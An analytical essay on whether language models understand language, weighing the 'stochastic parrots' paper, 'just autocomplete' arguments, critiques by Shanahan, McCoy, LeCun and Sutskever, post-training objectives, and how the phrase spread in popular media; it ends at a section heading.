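The passage, on pages 616 and 617, follows a sample of GPT-3's writing. Asked who led the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force, GPT-3 produced a long, orderly biography of Dmitry Utkin. Bender and colleagues call such text "seemingly coherent". They argue that people make sense of language by working out what the speaker believes and intends, even when reading text from a stranger. Readers do the same with GPT-3's answer, although Bender and colleagues think there are no beliefs or intentions behind it.

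"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. The model combines these forms according to probabilities about how they go together, "without any reference to meaning". The paper calls such a system a stochastic parrot.

The passage contains several claims, which need different kinds of evidence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that critics often combine such claims into a single charge that models lack any understanding of language. The table lists what Bender and colleagues offer in support of each claim, along with the denial from section 5.

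| Claim | Support in the paper |
|---|---|
| Models do well on tests without understanding language | Experiments with BERT and RoBERTa, and Bender and Koller's argument |
| A model's text has no communicative intent behind it | A variant of Bender and Koller's premise about training data, and an assertion about machines |
| A model's text draws on no model of the reader's mind | The same |
| A model's text draws on no model of the world | Assertion |
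| Readers supply the coherence | Research on conversation and on how people treat computers |
| Models recombine observed forms by probability | The definition of a language model, but only assertion for "haphazardly" |
| They do so without reference to meaning | Bender and Koller's argument |

The claim about readers has the best support. Psychologists have studied in detail how people in a conversation build shared knowledge, and other research has found that people respond socially to computers. This is a good reason not to trust the impression that a chatbot means what it writes. But people's readiness to see meaning where there is none doesn't prove that there is none in a given case. Bender and colleagues write that the reader's sense of implicit meaning is an illusion if one side of the exchange has no meaning, and they need their other claims to show that one side has none.

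Bender and colleagues write that a model's text can't have been grounded in intentions or an idea of the reader because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". In one sense this is true, since a base model never takes part in a conversation during training. But its training text includes many letters, arguments and interviews in which people shared thoughts with each other. A system might predict such text better if it kept track of what each person knows, so whether it learns to do so is a question for experiments. They also say that the machine can't share thoughts, but they give no evidence for this.

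*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), an early reply to Bender and Koller, accepts that a language model has no intent of its own and says that the human operator usually supplies it. But the paper questions whether intent is the right test of understanding. By that test, a scripted chatbot with a few built-in goals might count as understanding language better than a model that nearly matches people at reading comprehension. This makes it harder to conclude from a model's lack of intent that it understands nothing.

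The paper gives no separate argument for its claim that a language model's text isn't grounded in any model of the world. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't rule out such a model, because it could be less than a link between words and things. For example, a system might use text to build an internal record of which cities lie north of which, without connecting any name to a place. The lack of a listener during training doesn't rule this out either. This claim is perhaps the easiest in the passage to test, since researchers can look for such records inside a network.

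Bender and colleagues don't say how long the "sequences" are, which makes their claim about recombination ambiguous. If the sequences are long, they are describing copying, and elsewhere in the paper they cite evidence that models can reproduce pieces of their training data. If a sequence can be a single token, the description fits almost any new English sentence, including one written by a person. "Haphazardly" is also an odd word for a choice guided by probabilities learned from hundreds of gigabytes of text.

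*Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023) presents the whole definition as following from Bender and Koller's argument. Only the last part, about the lack of reference to meaning, could follow from it, and even that is stronger than what Bender and Koller wrote, given their concession about BERT. Other researchers at the time were less certain. In the chapter on understanding in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues agree that the models' lapses into incoherence suggest "stochastic parrots". But they ask whether the lapses reveal a permanent limit, and say they know of no definitive reason why future models could not come to understand.

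Footnote 22 to the passage adds a different test. Developers can place a language model inside a larger system that steers its writing towards a style or topic, but Bender and colleagues deny that this steering amounts to communicative intent. They write that one way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, "has accountability for the truth of the utterances produced".

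The footnote's test depends partly on people and institutions. Suppose an airline promised to honour whatever its chatbot told customers about refunds. Somebody would then answer for the chatbot's statements, although nothing inside the model had changed. By this test, the chatbot's words would come closer to having communicative intent behind them, but few people would say that it understood refunds better. In its summary of section 6, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" closely ties the risks of generated text to its entering conversations when nobody is accountable for it. That concern would remain even if experiments showed that language models have rich internal models of the world.

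### Objections that the paper is one-sided

Lissack (2021), a philosopher of science, wrote an early attack, *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots*. He accuses Bender and colleagues of presenting advocacy as research, hiding their assumptions, and listing harms without weighing them against benefits. He worked from a draft circulating in December 2020, and he discloses that he thought Gebru's departure from Google was appropriate.

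Lissack lists twelve assumptions that he says underlie the paper, including that an action is fair only if it also benefits the worst off, that nothing can offset environmental harm, and that systems with hidden workings are always inferior. He argues that readers who reject some of these would need a discussion of trade-offs before they could accept the recommendations. His example is energy use, where the draft reports how much energy it takes to train a model but not how often models are trained or what people gain from them.

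Some of this criticism is fair. In their abstract, Bender and Koller had called their work a position paper, while the 2021 paper is not labeled as one. The 2021 paper also gives far more space to drawbacks than to benefits, and its carbon dioxide figures mean little without some idea of how many people will use the resulting model.

Other parts of Lissack's attack don't fit the published version. Bender and colleagues write "we advocate" several times, so a careful reader can hardly miss their advocacy. They discuss captions as a benefit that might be lost, and ask researchers to consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Several of Lissack's twelve assumptions are more extreme than anything in the text. For example, Bender and colleagues ask researchers to put energy efficiency first, but someone can ask for that and still believe that some benefits offset environmental harm. His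 comparison with Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who invented data, is unreasonable because choosing real studies one-sidedly is a much lesser fault, and readers can check it.

The language technology researcher Yoav Goldberg was a more sympathetic critic, who had read an earlier draft and thought the final version much improved. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Goldberg (2021) endorses most of the content but makes two objections. The first is that the paper is wrong to focus on size, because a small model can also learn from bad data and is just as much a stochastic parrot. He is right that the definition applies to models of any size, but he goes too far in saying that none of the paper's criticisms are about size, since Bender and colleagues cite a finding that personal information is easier to extract from larger models.

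Goldberg also objects that Bender and colleagues want models to reflect the world as it should be and don't acknowledge the case for models that reflect language as people use it. A scholar studying political speeches, or a developer building an abuse filter, needs a model that can recognize slurs. Readers replied below his post that section 6 describes what could happen if such a model's text reached the public, and does not prescribe what every model should learn. Goldberg accepted this as a possible reading. Another reader said that papers built on the assumption that bigger is better rarely state it either.

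Neither critic disputes that language models are stochastic parrots. Lissack says it is dangerous to pass off GPT-3's paragraphs as "coherent thought", and he wants the public to be told continually that the output does not come from coherent reasoning.

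## What follows from training on next-token prediction

Bender and Koller's argument starts from the training data, and it would apply to any method of learning from text alone. People who call a language model "just autocomplete" start from the training task instead. They reason that a system trained to predict the next token can only predict tokens, and that predicting tokens isn't understanding. Other writers have drawn more careful conclusions from the same task about how to describe models, where they will make mistakes, and how reliable long answers can be.

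### The chain rule and the training loss

If a text x consists of the tokens x₁ to x_T, the chain rule of probability gives

p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and gave "the" a probability of 0.77 after "all", so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Researchers call a model autoregressive if it generates each token based on the ones before it.

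The chain rule applies to any distribution over texts, including the distribution of what a particular novelist might write, so using it assumes nothing about language. Each factor is by definition the probability of the text up to and including token t divided by the probability of the text up to the token before. When the factors are multiplied together, everything cancels except p(x). Knowing only that a system picks one token at a time from a list of probabilities is therefore not enough to determine anything about which texts it is likely to produce.

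Training on next-token prediction also doesn't imply that the system ignores everything beyond the next word. The probability of a token is the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations that begin with it. After "A grey animal with a trunk is called", the right probability for "an" depends on how likely "elephant" is to follow. The chain rule guarantees that correct next-token probabilities exist, but a given network may not be able to compute them accurately.

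Training reduces the log loss, which is −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) summed over the tokens. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.82 for "all" and 0.26 for "the". The loss for a token is zero if the model gave it probability 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so two systems that assign the same probabilities get the same loss, however they compute them.

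### Two ways to predict a sum

Suppose the training text contains 80 of the 100 possible sums of two one-digit numbers, including "3+5=8". One system stores these 80 sums in a lookup table, and another adds the numbers. Both give the right answer a probability of 0.99 for each of the 80, for a loss of 0.01 per sum. The adding system has the same loss on the other 20. The table has no entry for them, and if it spreads its probability evenly over the 19 possible answers, its loss is 2.94 per sum.

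The training objective doesn't determine which of these mechanisms a network ends up with. That depends on factors such as the network's size, the variety of the data and how training adjusts the weights. For example, a network couldn't store a table of all sums of two ten-digit numbers, because it wouldn't fit on any computer.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, give an example from GPT-4 that fits neither description neatly. GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, but it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2 when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common on the internet, while the second has no special use. So the correct answer didn't show that GPT-4 could reliably do this kind of calculation. But the wrong answer was only about 7% off, so GPT-4 probably wasn't guessing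 blindly.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme version of the lookup table, a machine with a stored reply to anything a person might say to it. The machine, now usually called Blockhead, would behave exactly like an intelligent adult, but most philosophers deny that it would be intelligent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* proposes treating "it is only a Blockhead" as the default hypothesis about a language model and looking for evidence against it. The obvious test is how the model handles unfamiliar cases. *Against LLM Reductionism* notes that a model that had learned only shallow patterns would do worse on data unlike its training data. Outsiders often can't run this test cleanly, because developers of commercial models rarely publish the training data.

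### Shanahan on "know" and "believe"

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues from the training task that we should be careful about the words we use to describe these models. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". According to Shanahan, we have really asked it which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast amount of public text. We ask the same kind of question with "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to". The model predicts likely next words in both cases, even though the first answer is a fact about the world and the second is a fact about a novel.

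Shanahan concludes that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He illustrates the difference with "Twinkle, twinkle". A model can predict that "little" comes next, but the resulting phrase doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

He applies this to what he calls the "bare-bones" model, the function that takes in tokens and returns probabilities. He thinks crediting this function with beliefs is a category mistake. He says a chatbot built around the model is at least the right kind of thing to have beliefs, but a simple one still has none, because it can't check what it writes against the world and revise accordingly.

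Shanahan's argument doesn't amount to "just autocomplete". He explicitly doesn't claim that a system based on a language model could never, in principle, deserve such words. He calls next-token prediction an engineering fact, but denies that models cut and paste fragments of their training text. He finds it noteworthy that prediction is enough to solve some reasoning problems a model has never seen, and attributes this to the "unimaginably complex" distribution the model has learned.

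Shanahan moves too quickly when he writes that a bare-bones model's internal mechanisms, "whatever they are", cannot be sensitive to whether its sentences are true. People write down many true things, so a mechanism that separated true statements from false ones might improve a model's predictions. Shanahan could answer that such a mechanism would only track what people tend to write. That may be true, but someone would have to examine the network to find out.

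Readers nevertheless took Shanahan for a reductionist who thinks a chatbot is nothing more than a next-token predictor. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejects that reading and regrets some of his wording. For example, he had written that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and now prefers "cast as". He also explains that when he said models don't literally have beliefs, he meant that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for them.

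Shanahan also ranks systems by how well the word "belief" fits them. He thinks the word belongs in situations like walking over to a pot, looking inside and reporting whether it is full of water, which a simple chatbot can't do. A system that takes in images comes closer, one that also retrieves web pages or runs code comes closer still, and one that controls a robot comes closest. Many assistants in 2026 can do all of this except control a robot, so by Shanahan's standard, "belief" needs fewer caveats for them than for the chatbots of 2022. His advice to check how a system works before describing it is still good, but a reader can't use his verdict on simple chatbots to dismiss later systems.

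### Traces of prediction in a model's mistakes

McCoy and colleagues use the training task to predict where models will do badly, a method they borrow from biology. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that lives on thousands of seeds it has hidden, has a better spatial memory than related birds that depend less on hidden food. Similarly, a system trained to predict internet text should be better at producing common text than rare text, even in tasks where how common the text is shouldn't matter.

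Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule, by which

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

When a network decodes a cipher, the input is the coded message and the output is the decoded one. Only one decoding fits the message, so the first factor should be enough to identify it. But the network will estimate that factor imperfectly, which leaves several candidates, and the second factor then favours the most ordinary text among them.

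McCoy and colleagues tested this with a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Some of the hidden messages were normal sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and others were improbable strings, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the normal sentences and 13% of the improbable strings. When they asked it to reverse a list of words, it succeeded 97% of the time if the result was a normal sentence and 53% if it was improbable.

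GPT-4 also did worse on rare versions of a task. When decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by 12 places, which is much less common online than a shift of 13, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for models than others, not that models can't do these tasks. They mostly used simple prompts, and they acknowledge that asking for step-by-step work can raise accuracy substantially. They leave the effects of post-training to later research. The results may reflect learning from text more than predicting it from left to right, since a gap-filling model trained on the same text might well favour ordinary sentences too.

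In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to work through problems before answering. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. The model scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters. The gap came back when they made the tasks harder. For instance, when all the words in a list began with "i", the model was better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse.

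o1-preview also remained sensitive to how probable the answer was. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, and it generally used more tokens when the answer was improbable. So the prediction held for a model with a different kind of training, although that training helped a great deal on rare tasks. Much stronger models have since replaced o1-preview, and these figures don't measure the effect in the systems of 2026.

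### LeCun's argument about compounding errors

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, reaches a much stronger conclusion. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) calls autoregressive language models "doomed". He argues that if each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He says this can't be fixed without a major redesign.

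| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra of LeCun's argument but notes that it assumes the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun's Harvard slide doesn't mention independence, but according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, he called it a strong assumption in an interview the same year. His slides for a September 2025 seminar, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, include the words "assuming independence of errors".

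The assumption about recovery matters more than the assumption that errors are independent. By the chain rule, the probability of making no errors is the product of the probabilities of getting each token right given that all the earlier ones were right. This is true whether or not errors are independent, and the product approaches zero unless the error rate falls quickly enough as the text goes on.

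Whether a model can recover from a mistake depends partly on what counts as a correct answer. Suppose a model writes "17 × 6 is 92. No, it's 102." This answer fails if every token has to be right, but few users would mind. If a correct answer may contain a mistake and its correction, the model's answer stayed within the set of correct answers when it wrote "92", so counting wrong tokens overestimates e.

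Even a modest ability to recover from errors changes the result. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token and, once it has gone wrong, a 10% chance at each token of getting back on track. In a long answer, the probability that it is on track at a given token falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, and stays there. Miranda proposes testing whether a formula that allows for recovery describes real systems better than LeCun's when a program checks their output, but reports no results yet.

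The best defence of LeCun appears in a forum discussion, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*. A base model learns from text that people wrote, but when it writes, it has to continue its own text. If it claims in a chess commentary that the queen has been captured when she hasn't, it has made a mistake that chess books rarely contain, and it may carry on as if the claim were true. Each mistake then makes the next one more likely. One participant found that GPT-4 played legal chess for about 30 moves, then lost track of the board and suggested three illegal moves.

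Another participant replies that a model working through a problem in writing can detect and correct a wrong answer, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. The gains from step-by-step work support this. If every extra token carried the same risk of permanent failure, writing out the steps would usually make the final answer worse.

A model that changes its approach isn't always correcting a mistake. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that two small models didn't change approach more often when their output was more uncertain, although they would be expected to if they were responding to doubt. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still treats an early error as the main structural weakness of these models. Its remedy is to add checkpoints where the model can erase and rewrite a shaky passage, while still writing token by token.

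LeCun's formula is a fair warning about base models that haven't been trained to deal with their own mistakes. It has held up badly as a forecast that autoregressive models are doomed, because it assumes errors are permanent and they often aren't. It was also never an argument about understanding. Even an accountant who understands every figure is more likely to make a mistake in a longer set of accounts.

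### From "trained to predict" to "cannot understand"

None of these arguments concludes that a system trained on prediction can't understand anything. The argument for that conclusion has two steps. The first is that because developers trained the model to predict the next token, that is all it does. The second is that something that only predicts tokens doesn't understand them.

The first step confuses what training rewards with what the network does to get the reward, as the lookup table and the adding system show. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this point in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) by comparing training to evolution. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either. He adds that, according to an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns largely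 by predicting its next sensory input. On that theory, if learning by prediction ruled out thought, it would rule it out in people too.

Alexander's comparison answers the inference well, but it can't show what a model has learned. He says that the inside of an AI "probably looks like a world-model", and writes as if a child could have learned to finish "three plus three is" only by learning to add, when the child could also have memorised the answer. His claim about world-models needs evidence from studies of models' internal workings, and he cites one.

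The second step of the argument commits what Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. The fallacy is to describe a system in simple, unflattering terms and conclude from this that it can't have some more impressive ability. By this reasoning, a piano can't produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings, and a brain can't think because it is only neurons firing.

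*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) asks why anyone who wants the most basic description of a language model should stop at prediction. The model computes its predictions with linear algebra, so by the same reasoning it would be "just a number cruncher". Anyone who thinks that description is true but leaves out something important could say the same of "next-token predictor".

Arguments of this form can be sound if they come with evidence that a system fitting the description could not have the ability. For example, we can prove from its description alone that a language model whose only input is the last token can't add. Its input is "=" after both "3+5=" and "2+2=", so it has to give the same probabilities in both cases. Nobody has offered a comparable proof for next-token prediction in general, where the network may use thousands of earlier tokens and combine them in complicated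 ways.

A defender of "just autocomplete" could use Bender and Koller's argument to conclude that language models lack understanding, but the comparison with autocomplete would add nothing to it. The conclusion would follow from the argument's definition of meaning and from training on text alone, so it would apply equally to a system that learned from the same text without predicting anything.

### Whether good prediction proves understanding

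Some admirers of language models make the opposite mistake. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in interviews in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. In his best-known example, a detective at the end of a novel is about to name the criminal. To predict the name, a model would have to follow the plot and work out who did it.

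Sutskever's argument is partly right. Understanding the plot would help a model predict the criminal's name, so training rewards it, and a model that could name the criminal in many unfamiliar novels would be hard to dismiss as a parrot. But the argument shows that understanding is one way to predict well, and its conclusion requires understanding to be the only way. The lookup table predicted 80 sums almost perfectly even though it couldn't add. Similarly, a model might name the criminal because it had seen the novel or a review of it, or partly because it had learned that the criminal is rarely the first suspect.

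A low average loss is also weak evidence about the hardest tokens. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and five equally likely suspects. A model that assigns each suspect a one-in-five chance has a loss of 1.61 on the culprit's name, while a model that predicts the right name with near certainty has a loss close to zero. Averaged over the whole book, the difference is 0.000016 per token, so the two models would have nearly identical scores. Only a test on the name itself would show which one could identify the culprit.

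Good prediction is also better evidence for some kinds of understanding than for others. *The Singleton Fallacy* argues that critics wrongly treat understanding as a single thing, and the same objection applies to Sutskever. Solving the case is good evidence that a model can keep track of motives and alibis, but much weaker evidence that it connects the word "knife" with knives, which is what Bender and Koller were asking about.

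### What post-training changes

Post-training replaces the prediction objective, at least in part. In the common method based on human ratings, developers use the raters' choices between responses to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a score. They then adjust the language model to get high scores without moving too far from where it started. For a prompt q and a response y, the standard objective is to maximise

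average of r(q, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from, usually a base model already trained on example responses. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π(y | q) / π₀(y | q)) over the responses that π produces. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. When a program can check the answers, developers can use the result as the reward, and some leave out the penalty.

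The best possible solution to this objective has a simple form:

π(y | q) ∝ π₀(y | q) × exp(r(q, y) / β)

Shanahan's example of an invented politician, Boris Frump, shows how it works. Suppose the starting model continues "Boris Frump is a" with extravagant praise 45% of the time, a crude insult 45% of the time and "well-known politician" 10% of the time. Raters prefer the neutral phrase, so it gets a reward of 4 and the others get 0. The neutral phrase then rises from 10% to 86% if β is 1, but only to 45% if β is 2, because the penalty is heavier.

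Shanahan describes the result as still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, but "slightly skewed". That description fits training with a heavy penalty. With a light penalty or none, the model may end up far from anything people typically write. The starting model still matters, because the reward multiplies probabilities the model already had. This fits McCoy and colleagues' suggestion that o1-preview still favoured likely text because it had probably also been trained heavily on next-word prediction.

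*A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that o1's better reasoning probably came from maximising reward rather than "solely minimising prediction errors". This kind of training also bears on LeCun's argument, because the model learns from its own responses, including their mistakes. If it makes a mistake but recovers and reaches the right answer, it gets the reward, so it has a chance to learn to recover.

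After post-training, a model still produces its output one token at a time. Post-training gives it a new distribution over responses, and by the chain rule any such distribution can be written as next-token probabilities. But it changes what those probabilities mean. When a base model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, that is a forecast, which can be checked against how often "all" follows "So long and thanks for" in real text. The 86% for "well-known politician" is how often the assistant will choose that phrase, not a forecast of what any document will contain. "Next-token predictor" is therefore an accurate name for a base model. For an assistant, it still describes the form of the output and most of the training history, but not what post-training rewards. The name doesn't identify the computation that produces the probabilities in either case.

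## How the claims changed as they were repeated

Mainly researchers used the phrase "stochastic parrot" until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It then spread to magazines, newspapers and dictionaries. Most of their readers had never seen Bender and Koller's definition of meaning and didn't know what else the 2021 paper was about.

### From a research paper to word of the year

The harshest judgement that people attach to "stochastic parrots", that language models are mindless, is older than the paper. In 2020, a week after OpenAI began giving selected people access to GPT-3, a news article appeared under the headline "OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless". People who hold this view may therefore not have got it from Bender and her co-authors.

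The phrase "stochastic parrots" was still fairly specialised in October 2022, when O'Toole (*Phrase*, 2022) nominated it on the American Dialect Society's mailing list as the most interesting phrase of 2021. He wrote that anyone currently studying computational linguistics had probably heard it. He had asked Bender where it came from, and she said she had coined it.

Five months later, in a New York Magazine profile of Bender titled *You Are Not a Parrot*, Weil (2023) reported that the phrase had "entered the tech lexicon", though not quite as Bender had intended. Weil wrote that technology executives loved it and programmers related to it. According to Language Log, however, it was most popular with people who wanted to minimise what ChatGPT could do. Both may be right, since some people used it to belittle the models and others used it jokingly about themselves.

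People could enjoy the phrase "stochastic parrot" without knowing the original paper's definition. In January 2024 the American Dialect Society voted it the AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT", "LLM" (large language model) and "hallucination". The next month, Resilience's *Beware of WEIRD Stochastic Parrots* (2024) collected recent headlines, including the New Yorker essay "Is My Toddler a Stochastic Parrot?" *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview with Bender, adds that Bill Gates had mentioned the phrase and that companies and products had taken it as a name.

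### How a blogger's sentence became the paper's

Ben Zimmer, who oversaw the selection of candidates for the vote, wrote about it in the Wall Street Journal. In the extracts that Language Log reproduces, he explains "stochastic parrots" with what looks like a quotation from the 2021 paper. The quotation describes large language models that write convincingly but "ultimately do not truly understand the meaning of the language they are processing".

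The same sentence appears word for word in an April 2023 blog post, *Stochastic Parrots* (Uddin, 2023), where it is the blogger's own summary. It almost certainly didn't come from the paper, which usually calls these systems "LMs". Bender recalled in the interview with her and her colleagues that the systems "weren't even called large language models yet".

The sentence had been repeated at least twice before Zimmer used it. Another blog post, The Daily Omnivore's *Stochastic Parrot* (2023), offered it that July as a less formal definition. An editor complained about the same words on *Talk:Stochastic parrot*, the discussion page for Wikipedia's article on the phrase, on 17 January 2024, the day before Zimmer's column. He may have found the sentence through Wikipedia, but that is a guess.

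Uddin admitted that he had only recently learned about the term, and he misread it as a fault that a model may or may not have. He listed symptoms, such as repeated phrases and fixed templates, and suggested comparing a model's scores "with and without stochastic parrots". Under the paper's definition, every language model is a stochastic parrot, so that comparison makes no sense.

Another change came from shortening a real quotation. In their 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues claimed that a language model is a system for stitching together linguistic forms "it has observed in its vast training data". Weil instead wrote that a stochastic parrot "is an entity" for stitching forms together, and replaced the words about training data with an ellipsis. The Daily Omnivore also has "entity" and the same ellipsis. The shortened version isn't false, but it defines a category, so readers can ask whether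 a particular chatbot belongs to it. Bender and colleagues had treated that question as settled by how the system works.

### Language models become "AI"

The 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues is about language models. Its abstract opens with the "ever larger language models" of the previous three years and gives examples such as BERT and GPT-3. The headline on Zimmer's column, however, described "stochastic parrot" as "A Name for AI That Sounds a Bit Less Intelligent".

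Artificial intelligence also includes chess programs and systems that look for tumours in X-rays. Many of these don't process language, so an argument about what text leaves out doesn't apply to them. Neither paper supports broadening the claim to artificial intelligence in general, and Bender rejects the broader label. In slides for a talk in September 2023, Bender writes that "generative AI", the usual name for systems that produce text, images or sound, is "Not 'AI'". Zimmer's text, unlike the headline, correctly refers to large language models.

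Less obviously, "language model" came to mean a different kind of product. Bender says in the interview with her and her colleagues that in late 2020 people mostly used language models as parts of larger systems. A transcription program, for example, would use one to choose the most likely of several sentences that matched the audio. By 2023 most readers would have taken "language model" to mean a chat assistant with a lot of post-training. Because the term stayed the same, people could apply the claim to chat assistants without deciding to extend it.

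### The condition about training disappears

Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained only on string prediction, and said that photographs or records of successful communication might make a difference. Weil retells the octopus story and writes that language models, like the octopus, "have no access to real-world, embodied referents". This was roughly true of ChatGPT at the time, apart from the human ratings in its training. But she presents it as a fact about language models in general, so a reader wouldn't know that the conclusion depends on the training data. Two weeks after her profile, OpenAI announced GPT-4, which could take images as input.

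Zimmer's column, published ten months later, doesn't mention any condition. He writes that sceptics use the phrase to point out that language models "are not capable of understanding language" and "have been programmed to parrot back" plausible text. The word "programmed" also suggests that engineers wrote the behaviour by hand, whereas it came from training.

In an interview with her and colleagues recorded in October 2024, Bender argues that the condition still holds where it matters. She says that language models deal in "form only" because their training data is "literally sequences of letters". That was an accurate description of base models trained on text. To apply it to assistants that also learned from images and ratings, she would need to show that the extra training adds too little to count.

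The papers partly caused this change. In Section 5 of the 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues had already denied that systems built on BERT understood language, though most of those systems had further training on human-labelled examples. People who later ignored post-training were extending what Bender and colleagues had done.

### A definition of meaning becomes "understands nothing"

Bender and Koller define understanding as recovering what a speaker was trying to communicate, but popular retellings rarely include this definition. Wiktionary's undated entry for *stochastic parrot* says only that the model "does not truly understand" the language it processes. "Truly" suggests a standard, but the entry doesn't give one.

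The editors who argued on Wikipedia's talk page in January 2024 were using at least two ideas of understanding, none of them Bender and Koller's definition. One editor asked what it means to "truly understand" something and whether anybody had tested it. He compared the article to an entry on an imaginary creature called a "bloofgorf", written as if someone had seen one. Another replied that all AI producers acknowledge that their models don't understand language, which was wrong, since Sutskever of OpenAI had argued the opposite in 2023. A third thought the consensus was that language models can't solve problems, but admitted having no source.

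Weil handles this better than most because she lets readers see that the dispute depends on a definition. She reports the view of Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, that a word's meaning can consist in the contexts where it appears, and explains that on this view language models are not like the octopus. But she overstates the earlier agreement when she writes that philosophers and linguists had shared Bender's view until recently. Conceptual role theories, like the one Piantadosi and Hill defend, are decades older than ChatGPT.

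Journalists are not to blame for all of this. The introduction to the 2021 paper states that language models "are not performing natural language understanding", without defining the term there. The outline of Bender's September 2023 slides includes the heading "Why language models don't 'understand'", though the quotation marks show that the word is in question. It is therefore accurate to report that Bender says language models don't understand language. But neither the 2021 paper nor Bender and Koller's supports the stronger claim that they understand nothing. Bender and Koller thought BERT had probably learned something about meaning, and a model could fail their test while keeping track of facts, arguments and characters in a story.

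### "Just" turns a description into a ranking

O'Toole's 2022 summary says that influential researchers consider the models' capabilities overestimated, and concludes that "these models should be considered merely 'stochastic parrots'." Actuaries Digital's *The Rise of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) defined a large language model as "simply a statistical model" trained to predict text, and then added "That's all." This definition is very close to the one in the 2021 paper, but "simply" and "That's all" add the claim that there is nothing else worth knowing about the system.

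Readers could reasonably infer "merely" from what Bender and colleagues wrote, though they didn't use the word. Their sentence about stitching forms together begins "Contrary to how it may seem when we observe its output", so they clearly wanted to lower readers' opinion of the output. "Haphazardly" and "parrot" have the same effect. O'Toole therefore made an existing tone explicit. It is a larger step to treat that low opinion as evidence, by arguing that a model can't have solved a problem because it is only a parrot.

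The history of "just autocomplete" is harder to trace, because no founding paper introduced it and people use many versions, including "glorified autocomplete" and "autocomplete on steroids". At least one early comparison was a compliment. Avoid Boring People's *Doctor GPT-3*, an undated introduction to GPT-3 for general readers, calls it "an amazing autocomplete function" and immediately describes the many kinds of task it can do. The author wanted to explain how a system that only adds words to a text could be so versatile.

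In the opinion article *The AI reasoning myth*, Lisikh uses almost the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. He calls models such as ChatGPT and Grok "supercharged autocomplete engines" and says they work with "No rules, no logic — just statistical guessing". According to his subtitle, they can't think "and never will".

"Amazing" and "supercharged" both mean that the system is far better than a phone's autocomplete, so the difference must come from each author's other beliefs. Lisikh's reasons are that the architecture doesn't implement logical inference, and that word prediction stays the "core trick" however large the model gets. The first holds only if a network can't learn to follow a rule unless someone built the rule in. Even the small adding system in the previous section's example would be a counterexample if training produced it. The second is true of the form of the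 output, but it doesn't establish how the network computes its predictions. Both points would be just as strong without the comparison to autocomplete.

### Recombination becomes copying

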